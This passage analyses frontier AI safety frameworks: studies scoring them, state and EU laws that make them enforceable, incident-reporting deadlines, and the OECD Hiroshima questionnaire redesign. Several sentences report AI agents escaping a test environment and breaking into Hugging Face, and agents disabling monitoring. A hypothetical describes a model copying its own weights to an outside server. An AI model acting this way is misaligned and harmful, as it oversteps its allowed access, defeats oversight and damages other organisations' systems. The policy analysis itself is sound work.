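Companies could fix some of the worst features of their safety documents without spending longer on writing them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave most credit to firm, detailed commitments. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

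The standard is demanding, and the researchers expected low scores from such a young industry. But a company that matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. All the wording that earned those highest scores is public, so a company with little time could borrow it.

The researchers marked companies down for phrases such as "we may consider". Writing "we will" takes no longer, but "may" lets a company avoid making a promise, which fits legal caution or weak incentives much better than overload. The same is true of the median score of zero for having an executive dedicated to risk, because appointing one is expensive but reporting the appointment takes only a sentence.

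These ratings cover what companies promise in a single document, so they miss good practices that a company never wrote down and promises that it doesn't keep. They also can't show whether a company would have written a better safety framework if it had fewer other documents to write. SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, by G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the version that the researchers rated.

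In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the same companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's changelog or announcement identified the changes. The published accounts missed 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general topic counts as identifying a change. Overworked staff could easily leave changes out, but they should be about as likely to omit a change that strengthened a commitment as one that weakened it. By the stricter measure, the accounts missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. They missed a larger share of the weakening changes in seven of the eight revisions.

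Zhu does not infer that companies were hiding anything, since the staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new. The exact figures are also uncertain, because AI models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. Still, overload alone does not explain why the accounts are lopsided.

### What companies leave out

If secrecy explains poor reports, companies should avoid the same sensitive subjects wherever they report, and the Transparency Index largely supports this. Companies met 15% of its indicators on the size and contents of their training data and 26% of those on computing power, compared with 69% of those on their acceptable use policies. Companies can quickly cite an existing usage policy, so saving time may explain part of the gap. But companies also gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive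 advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google explained that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals and attackers work out how it builds its models. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have a further reason to say little about their training data. Companies with such reasons would probably leave the same gaps even if the index were the only questionnaire they received.

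Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked well beyond AI developers in *Unmitigated?*, a study from MIT. They collected 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge none. Most of these companies presumably answer few or no voluntary AI frameworks, so overload can't be why they don't acknowledge the risks.

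Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. A company can acknowledge either risk in a sentence, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the difference. Discrimination is familiar to lawyers and investors, and the Hiroshima questionnaire covers biased data. A company may worry that listing misalignment in its annual report would alarm shareholders when its rivals never mention it.

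OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025, and including them might well have raised the 15%. There can't be many general-purpose developers among the 200 companies, so a few of them could change either percentage a lot. The study also measures only what companies acknowledge in public, and a company may manage risks it never mentions or do nothing about those it does.

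### The best case for overload

The first Hiroshima reports look as if they were written by people with too many forms to fill in, because they use links and refer back to earlier answers. Large companies, which tend to respond to the most frameworks, also used links the most.

Participation in the Transparency Index also fell as the frameworks multiplied. Fourteen companies prepared their own reports for it in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The researchers sent their requests in late April 2025, about two weeks after the first Hiroshima deadline, and one company declined because its team was too busy. Anthropic, which had just filed its Hiroshima report, let the researchers compile its Index entry, though it had prepared its own the year before. Google and OpenAI filed Hiroshima reports and also prepared their own Index reports. Other companies gave reasons unrelated to time. One said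 that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to enterprises, though the three highest scorers do.

Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments is probably the clearest example of overlap affecting a report. The page lists each commitment alongside what the company has done about it. Wang and colleagues praise it, partly because it shows how a global company can handle overlapping commitments. Anthropic sensibly linked to this page in its Hiroshima report instead of repeating the information. The links make the report harder to read, but they don't reduce what the company discloses overall. Overlap can therefore explain where a company puts its information much better than it can explain why some information isn't published anywhere.

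Links and repetition have other explanations too. Links suit cautious lawyers because a company can edit its own web pages at any time. The Hiroshima questionnaire is repetitive, so a company would repeat itself even if it reported under no other framework. Anthropic copied the same refusal 27 times in the Transparency Index, but the reason it gave was secrecy. Better evidence of overload would be paragraphs that a company wrote for one framework and pasted into its report for another, where they don't quite fit. Nobody appears to have looked for them, although software that detects copied text would make the search fairly easy.

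Lack of staff is a more convincing explanation for small firms. Bogen and colleagues suggest that limited resources may be why smaller developers wrote so little about governance. But small firms usually report under few frameworks, so one long questionnaire may be too much for them even without overlap. A shorter form or outside help would do more for them than mutual recognition.

### How far the cause is known, and how to find out

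None of these studies compares the same company's reports under more and fewer frameworks, so none can show how much overlap matters. Overlap probably accounts for much of the linking in large developers' reports and for some refusals to take part. It doesn't explain well why developers hedge their promises, leave out safety results and don't discuss training data. Secrecy and weak incentives explain those problems better, but it isn't clear from the existing evidence which of the two matters more, since the companies with the most to protect often have the customers who ask the least. Vague questions clearly made some answers worse, and they are the easiest problem to fix.

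The most obvious way to learn more is to follow the same companies before and after a new framework arrives and compare them with similar companies that it does not affect. Researchers have done this for climate reporting. After the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite.

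As an invented example for AI, suppose the share of specific answers in Hiroshima reports fell from 50% to 40% among companies that signed the EU code, and from 50% to 45% among companies that did not. Five points of the signatories' 10-point fall would probably have happened anyway, leaving at most five to attribute to the code. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because companies choose whether to sign, and those that do may differ in other ways.

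The OECD could avoid this problem by randomly assigning companies to two groups. In the first year, one group would submit reports they had already written for another framework and answer only the questions those reports did not cover. The other group would complete the whole questionnaire, and the two would swap the following year. Because only about 30 companies file at a time, comparing each company's two submissions would give a clearer result than comparing two groups of 15. The order would have to be random because a company that has completed the full questionnaire once can reuse its answers a year later.

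Companies would log their hours, and people who did not know which group a company was in would score its answers. The scorers would have to include any linked pages, saved on the day of filing. Otherwise, a group might seem to disclose more only because it used fewer links. Zhu's study is a useful example of how to track documents over time, but its results are also a reason not to leave the scoring to AI. The AI models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the company had properly announced the change. If the reduced questionnaire saved many hours but did not improve the answers, overlap would be a real burden on companies but not the reason for poor reports.

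The same study could test the other explanations. The OECD could send sample answers to half the companies in each group to see how much vague questions contribute to poor reports. It could also ask every company to file a confidential version of its report as well as a public one. If the confidential answers were much fuller, that would suggest companies are withholding information. The EU's AI Office could make a similar comparison now, because companies already send it their unredacted documents. If a company has given the AI Office a precise account of its thresholds but published a vague one, its staff had time to work out the answer and the company chose not to publish it.

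## What changes when a voluntary commitment becomes enforceable

If safety documents are poor because nobody punishes a bad one, penalties should improve them. Penalties could also make them worse, because lawyers who expect a fine for every broken promise will want fewer and looser promises. There is now some evidence on both, since the largest developers have had to decide which commitments to put into documents a government can enforce.

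### How a promise gains legal force

Under California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company's own promises become legal duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum applies whether the developer breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident. The law also goes beyond what the Seoul signatories promised by requiring the developer to send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from using its own models internally, every three months unless it arranges another schedule.

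Legislators left each company to decide how strict its framework should be, so a case can depend on the company's exact wording. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early example. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not do. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and disagreed that it was.

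California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the current version and describes it honestly.

In the EU code, by contrast, the drafters fixed the contents and a company chooses only whether to sign. Under guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the European Commission still expects a company that does not sign to explain how its own measures satisfy the AI Act, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the code. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to assess itself against the code anyway. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

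Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. One violation in California would cost the same developer at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, although a case could involve many violations.

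General laws against deception and negligence can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims. Florida had already sued in June, on grounds including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation,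 according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Suits over deception give companies a reason to be vague. American courts generally treat broad boasts as "puffery", which no sensible customer relies on. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as once writing that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". It would be hard to prove in court that the company broke that commitment. By contrast, a statement that a test environment has no route to the internet is either true or false. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence, including its report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. But he also accused the company of a lack of transparency, so silence might not have protected it.

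In negligence cases, American courts usually treat an industry's standards as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In 1932, an appeals court held a tug owner liable for having no working radios on board, although most tugs had none. A court could therefore measure a developer against the Seoul commitments even if it never signed them, and a developer that kept them could still be found negligent. It's unclear how much weight a judge would give to commitments this general.

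### What New York and Illinois add, and whether Congress will override them

A developer that has written a framework for California's SB 53 has done much of the work required by New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports, but METR finds the two laws otherwise quite similar.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before it can operate a frontier model there. Operating without one carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. From 1 January 2028, the developer must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends corrections. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted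 copy of the report, so the public will see more of these audits than of those under the White House accord. As METR reads the law, an auditor would establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and published the results, but would not judge whether the model is safe.

According to CSIS, earlier drafts of SB 53 and RAISE also required outside checks, but legislators removed them before the final votes. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent AI audits and another that creates a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

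As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides any of these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to identify "onerous" state laws and challenge them in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department set up its litigation task force in January. By May, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and two other parts of the plan had stalled.

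Congress could override the states. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish frameworks and undergo audits every six months. Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. A developer preparing for January should probably assume that the New York and Illinois deadlines will hold.

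### One theft of model weights under four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an outsider has copied the weights of its newest model. The developer has signed the EU code and is subject to all three state laws. If they all run from the moment of discovery, the deadlines in METR's summary are as follows.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What makes the theft reportable |
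|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March (72 hours) | It meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March (72 hours) | It meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident |
| EU code | AI Office | Saturday 6 March (5 days) | The theft itself |
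| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March (15 days) | Someone dies or is injured as a result |

The last column matters most. Under the EU code, the loss of the weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer has to report it even if the thief never runs the model. In California, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody has been hurt as of 1 March, so the developer apparently does not have to report the theft to California. The New York and Illinois laws are similar to California's in most respects, so the same may be true there, but the company's lawyers would have to check both definitions within three days.

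Now suppose that on Monday 12 April the developer learns that criminals have used the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient has died. California's 15 days start then and end on 27 April. If the death also meets the New York and Illinois definitions, the reports to those states are due on 15 April. In the EU the developer has ten days to report a death, but only two if the shutdown counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If more patients are in immediate danger, the state laws require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

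If the model had instead copied its own weights to an outside server, that would still be a breach under the EU code. In California it might be reportable even without any injury, because a separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

The AI Office also expects follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the developer considered the theft resolved on 10 May, its interim reports would be due by 3 April and 1 May and its final report by 9 July. But it isn't obvious when a theft of weights is resolved, since nobody can force the thief to return every copy. A developer that never declared the theft resolved would write about 13 interim reports a year.

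The developer could put the same basic facts (what the thief took, when, and how the company found out) into every report, but it could not easily send everyone the same text. By Thursday morning it may know only that the weights were stolen, whereas the AI Office will eventually want the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. An emergency agency needs to know what the stolen model could help someone do, and how soon. California's duty depends on whether the theft "led to" a death, and saying that it did would be a damaging admission if the patient's family sued. The Illinois report goes to the state's attorney general, so the company's lawyers will probably want to examine each sentence before the 72-hour deadline. If the company blames an outsider in Thursday's report and an employee in Saturday's, it will have to explain the difference to both recipients.

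At least one developer would accept a simpler rule. In a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) defined a critical safety incident to include any theft of a covered model's weights, whether or not it causes injury.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a similar gap. California's law did not require anyone to report it, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential data. Such definitions take a long time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the US passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure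 in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

### Whether enforceable documents are vaguer

A law like SB 53 gives developers a reason to word their commitments loosely. A developer that promises outside testers four weeks with each model breaks the law if it gives them three, but one that promises outside testing "as appropriate" can hardly break it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by citing unclear wording.

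Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a framework for legal compliance that is separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It explained at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is both its framework for California and the public summary of the one it gives the AI Office. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, partly to cover practices that exceed legal requirements.

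Companies have good reasons to keep two documents. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's definition covers far smaller disasters, and using the term both ways in a single document would be confusing. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. But keeping two documents leaves some of a company's most ambitious promises outside the one that California enforces most directly.

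OpenAI's legal document and its voluntary policy are about equally precise on at least one important threshold. In the legal document, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, the same baseline OpenAI had used in its voluntary policy. The tiers for cyberattacks are also fairly concrete. The third covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

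The legal document is less definite than OpenAI's 2025 Hiroshima report about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The report tied a specific requirement to each of OpenAI's two risk ratings, High and Critical, but the legal document doesn't attach a required action to any tier. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", and calls the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "a holistic judgment". OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. It was already using outside evaluators a year earlier, so OpenAI commits to less in the legal document than it was already doing.

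Other parts of the legal document are firmer. OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also names the subsidiary responsible for compliance on each side of the Atlantic. The law has also led companies to write about subjects they had left out. Most safety policies didn't cover manipulation, a risk the EU code requires companies to address, but Anthropic now includes it in its compliance framework. OpenAI covers it too, though it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers. The version sent to the AI Office may contain more.

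Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy at around the same time. In earlier versions, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the third version, of February 2026, and described the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It gave competition as the reason, arguing that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Fear of penalties doesn't explain the change very well, because Anthropic had moved its legal duties into a separate document two months before and so had less reason to soften this one for legal purposes.

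OpenAI's wording on consequences and outside testing gives some support to the claim that enforceability makes documents vaguer, but its thresholds give very little. One company's text can't settle the question, especially since safety frameworks contained much hedging before any of these penalties existed. A better test would compare the same passages in many companies' frameworks before and after January 2026.

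### Whether penalties make statements more reliable

The main reply to the worry about vagueness is that a modest promise a company keeps can be worth more to a reader than a precise one it abandons when a rival catches up. Anthropic, a developer itself, has made this argument. When it endorsed SB 53, it cited as a benefit that companies would be accountable for their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It later argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

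The law also makes a broken promise easier to discover. If a company skipped a promised test, normally only people inside it, such as those who were supposed to run the test, would know. Employees in California can report a breach of a company's published safety policy to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give staff who work on risk an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

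Anthropic's policy shows a limit to this argument. SB 53 did not stop the company from withdrawing its promise to act regardless of competitors, because the promise was in the voluntary document. Anthropic explained the change openly and recorded it in the changelog. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. A company can also weaken the framework that SB 53 requires, provided it publishes the new version, but the published reasons would still be useful to readers. Zhu found that companies' own accounts often omitted changes that weakened a voluntary commitment. A company that left such a change out of its explanation to California might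 now be making a false statement about risk.

A promise in the voluntary document can still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, and Bonta's suit against OpenAI is about public promises in general. A company that described its voluntary policy as current practice while ignoring it could be liable under SB 53 or the law Bonta is suing under.

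Nobody appears to have measured whether companies keep enforceable AI commitments more often than voluntary ones. The effect probably depends on how likely a penalty is and how much it hurts. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, though bad publicity could add to the penalty. The Illinois audits should provide better evidence from 2028, because an outside auditor will have to compare each company's framework with what the company did. The audits will work best where the framework is specific. An auditor can check whether testers had four weeks with a model, but a company that wrote only that it "may" consult outside experts would pass without having consulted any.

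## Mapping frameworks onto each other and reporting once

A company that reports to an Illinois auditor and the EU's AI Office, and also publishes a Hiroshima report, describes many of the same practices in all three places. Several technical remedies would let it use one description for more than one framework while leaving every framework in force. From least to most ambitious, they are a crosswalk between frameworks, a shared glossary, a common core of questions with add-on modules, and a single machine-readable record from which software produces each report. Anyone willing to do the work can draw up a crosswalk or a glossary, but a common core works only if the frameworks' sponsors change their forms.

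### Crosswalks

A crosswalk matches each requirement of one framework to the nearest requirement of another, so staff do not have to research a question they have already answered for the other framework. They still have to adapt the answer and get it approved.

NIST has published several crosswalks for its own framework, including one with Singapore in 2023 and one with Japan in 2024. Its earliest, from January 2023, covers the OECD's AI principles and the draft AI Act, but neither the Hiroshima code nor the EU code existed then. For those two, the closest thing to an official comparison seems to be the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a blog article on where the 2026 Hiroshima questionnaire and the EU's rules intersect and diverge. A small crosswalk of all three might look like this:

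| Subject | Hiroshima code and 2026 questionnaire | NIST framework | EU code, safety chapter | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for risk | Action 5; which roles have "final accountability" | Govern 2.1: documented roles and responsibilities that staff understand | Clear responsibilities at all levels | Full |
| Review by people who did not build the model | Action 1; a tick box for "independent third-party red teaming" | Measure 1.3: internal experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Partial |
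| Incidents | Action 4; whether the company shares reports, and with whom | Manage 4.3: communication with those affected, and a process for recovery | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Partial |
| Forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier | Nothing | Nothing | Estimated dates or probabilities | Gap |

The first row is a full match. If a company writes that its chief executive decides on each release and that a named safety committee can delay it, the same paragraph works in all three places.

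The second row shows how a partial match can mislead. Suppose a company's security team, which had no part in building a model, reviews it before release. That is enough for NIST, which accepts internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A coordinator who sees a match in the table might copy the paragraph into the EU model report, where the company should describe outside evaluators. Copying in the other direction would be safe, because a company that has hired outside evaluators for the EU code has also done what NIST suggests. A match can therefore hold in only one direction, and the coordinator can't tell which from the word "partial". A better crosswalk would have a column for each direction and a note of what is missing.

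The gap in the last row does less harm. An empty cell warns the company that it has to write something new.

The number of crosswalks also grows quickly as frameworks are added. Mapping each of nine frameworks directly onto every other takes 36 tables. Using one framework as a hub and mapping the other eight onto it takes only eight tables, but partial matches become less reliable when a company chains two of them. For example, if one framework requires an internal review and another requires an outside one, both match the NIST item, which allows either, but they don't match each other.

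Even matching a questionnaire to the code behind it takes judgement. The OECD's form links its third section to five of the Hiroshima code's 11 actions and its sixth section to three. A table in the guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which cites the OECD's own 2025 analysis, lists one fewer action for each section. One of the links on which they differ is between the sixth section and action 7, on content provenance. That link made sense in 2025, when the sixth section had a question about provenance research. The OECD has since moved the question to the fifth section but still lists action 7 under the sixth. Because even the OECD's own cross-references can go out of date, a table that covers several sponsors' documents will need regular maintenance, and it isn't obvious who would pay for it.

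A crosswalk has no legal force either. The OECD warns alongside its list of reports that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

### A shared glossary

Many partial matches arise because frameworks define the same word differently. To compile a shared glossary, people collect each framework's definitions of terms such as "incident" and "risk", then either agree on one definition for each term or list the differences side by side. The first part of the US and Japan's crosswalk, from April 2024, compared terminology.

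The main saving is in the time staff spend working out what a question means. ABEJA, for instance, had trouble with "unreasonable risk" in the first Hiroshima round. The French trade publication Alliancy reported from the launch of the 2026 questionnaire that participants still used the same vocabulary in several senses (*Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*).

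A glossary helps only if its definitions match how the people filling in the form use the terms. A footnote to the OECD's 2026 form defines red-teaming as emulating an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture", which is how cybersecurity staff use the term. AI developers usually mean something wider, including attempts to get dangerous chemistry advice out of a chatbot. A company that runs only tests like that could take the footnote literally and leave the red-teaming box empty, while a rival that runs the same tests but skips the footnote ticks it. The Japanese ministry's glossary has nearly the same definition, taken partly from NIST, so it has the same problem.

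A glossary can show a legal definition, such as California's definition of "catastrophic risk", next to a company's own, but only legislators can change the legal one. The comparison could still stop someone from copying a sentence about risk into a report where it would mean something else.

### A common core with modules

Under a common core, the sponsors of several frameworks agree on the wording of one set of questions, and each adds a module of questions specific to its own framework. A company answers the core once and then completes the modules that apply to it. This would reduce the work of rewriting and approving answers, which a crosswalk barely affects, provided that each sponsor accepts the shared answers.

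Harmonisation could draw on a few existing designs. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) sorts questions by stage of development and by who should answer (executives, senior managers or developers). It also connects detailed questions to broader ones, so an engineer's answer about a particular test can support an executive's answer about whether the company tests its models properly. For incidents, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria that countries can share while tailoring their responses to their own laws. Those criteria might work for reporting the basic facts that every regulator wants after a theft of model weights, but they wouldn't settle the deadlines or whether a theft counts as an incident before anyone has used the model.

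Saeri and colleagues would choose the core by risk. All large companies would report on a few risks that nearly everyone faces, then on risks to which their sector is especially vulnerable, and finally on risks they are responsible for because of their role in the AI supply chain. A bank that deploys AI would cover cyberattacks because every large company would, fraud because it is a bank, and interactions between AI agents because it is a deployer. They borrow from climate reporting, where companies account separately for their own emissions and for emissions from what they buy and sell.

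It is hard to decide what belongs in the core. A core limited to what everyone already requires would be small, since CSIS found only four obligations common to all nine texts it compared. But if every sponsor adds the questions it wants, the core will become another long questionnaire. There is already pressure to add more. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an opinion piece from the industry's perspective, proposes extending the Hiroshima framework to computing providers and chipmakers, and adding findings from tests of frontier models.

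### How the OECD redesigned the Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima questionnaire is the best test of these ideas so far, because the G7 and the OECD planned to avoid duplication before they launched the first version. From 9 July to 6 September 2024, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft. They included global technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), the next steps were to map existing reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication and streamline efforts, where possible", and then to use that mapping to streamline the questionnaire's text.

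Under the plan, the text had to stay aligned with the Hiroshima code, so the OECD couldn't drop any of the 11 actions just because companies already reported on it elsewhere. The OECD may have carried out the mapping, but its 2025 questionnaire shows little sign of it and names no other AI framework. Companies also found the questionnaire repetitive.

Ema and colleagues, who studied the first round of reporting, wanted the OECD to merge overlapping items and to offer either separate templates for developers and service providers or one form with common and optional sections. They also wanted readers to be able to search the reports item by item and see earlier versions, which disappeared when a company filed an update. A "delta reporting" field would let each company state what had changed since its last report.

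Bogen and colleagues proposed a stable core with modules that the OECD could update as the technology changed. For small firms, they suggested guidance suited to their size and a limited set of minimum expectations. They also wanted short worked examples of good answers on each topic. A good answer on risk might explain how the company ranks its risks, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, and who makes the final decision when the risk is high.

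After a second pilot, with organisations from seven countries, the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. A count of the questions in the two forms shows what changed:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sections | 7 | 7 |
| Main questions | 39 | 31 |
| Follow-up questions | 8 | 43 |
| Main questions that start with tick boxes or a fixed choice | 1 | 30 |
| Answers to write or link to, if everything applies | 38 | About 30 |
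| Main questions recommended for deployers | 39 | 22 |

The form has fewer main questions but many more follow-ups, partly because the OECD split up questions that had contained three or four others. A model developer to which every question applies has about 30 answers to write or link to, roughly a fifth fewer than before. Deployers benefit more, with about 22 answers if they stick to the questions recommended for them. In four places, a deployer can also tick a box to show that its contracts leave a security task to its model or infrastructure supplier. In 2025 it would have had to explain this in its own words or write "not applicable".

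The new form is close to a common core with modules. The OECD recommends 21 of the 31 questions for all three roles (model developers, application developers and deployers) and the other ten for one or two of them. But it recommends 30 questions for each kind of developer, and 29 of them are the same, so a company that trains a frontier model gets almost the same form as one that builds a travel-booking app on top of it. The only question solely for model developers is about the sources of their training data. The form falls well short of the role-specific modules that Microsoft's staff had suggested.

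The only official figure for how long the form takes to complete is an OECD estimate of three to four hours, given in the instructions for the 2026 pilot. The time depends on how easily a company can find the information and coordinate its staff. If the pilot form was about as long as the final one, which has 74 main and follow-up questions, the estimate allows two or three minutes per question. That might be enough time to enter an answer that colleagues have already approved, but hardly enough to get their approval. Better figures may follow, because the final form has an optional question on total staff time and annual expenses. However, the question covers "compliance activities" in general, so one company might count a week spent on the report and another its whole compliance department.

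### Whether the new form reduces duplication

The OECD presents version 2.0 as a way to make risk management systems work together. Salesforce, which filed in the first round, makes a similar case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. The form now mentions NIST's framework, the ISO/IEC standards, the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and readers can see from the ticked boxes which of them a company uses. But ticking a box doesn't save the company any work, because it doesn't let the company skip any questions. The OECD's pilot rules required companies to answer every question, including any on testing, security and governance that they had already answered for the EU.

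The OECD has gone further with the New Delhi commitments. One question in its form covers whether a company publishes statistics on how people use its AI, and a tick box in another covers tests across languages and cultures. Notes in the form link both to the commitments made at the summit. A company that signed in New Delhi can therefore report its progress once, through the OECD form, and the Indian government doesn't need its own questionnaire. These additions make the form longer for everyone else, including companies that weren't at the summit.

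The form still contains some repetition. Two questions in different sections cover rewards for people who report security flaws. In the downloadable version, the item on whether a national AI safety institute took part in testing appears twice in one question.

The OECD took up other proposals only in part. Many follow-up questions now have examples in brackets, but the form gives no sample answers. A company states its role and can add its size, but readers can browse the OECD's list only by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues had wanted readers to be able to find all the small deployers, for example. The form has no field for what has changed since last year and no question about whether anyone outside the company has audited the report.

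It is hard to tell from participation whether the new design appeals to frontier developers. The OECD's (2026) list of organisations that pledged to use it includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic still filed a report, as did OpenAI and Microsoft, but Amazon and Mistral had not filed by the end of November. Meta and xAI did not take part in the first round either. The OECD has begun to analyse the new reports in two blog posts, *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*. The second covers AI systems that act on their own, a subject with no question in the 2025 form.

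### Easy forms and informative answers

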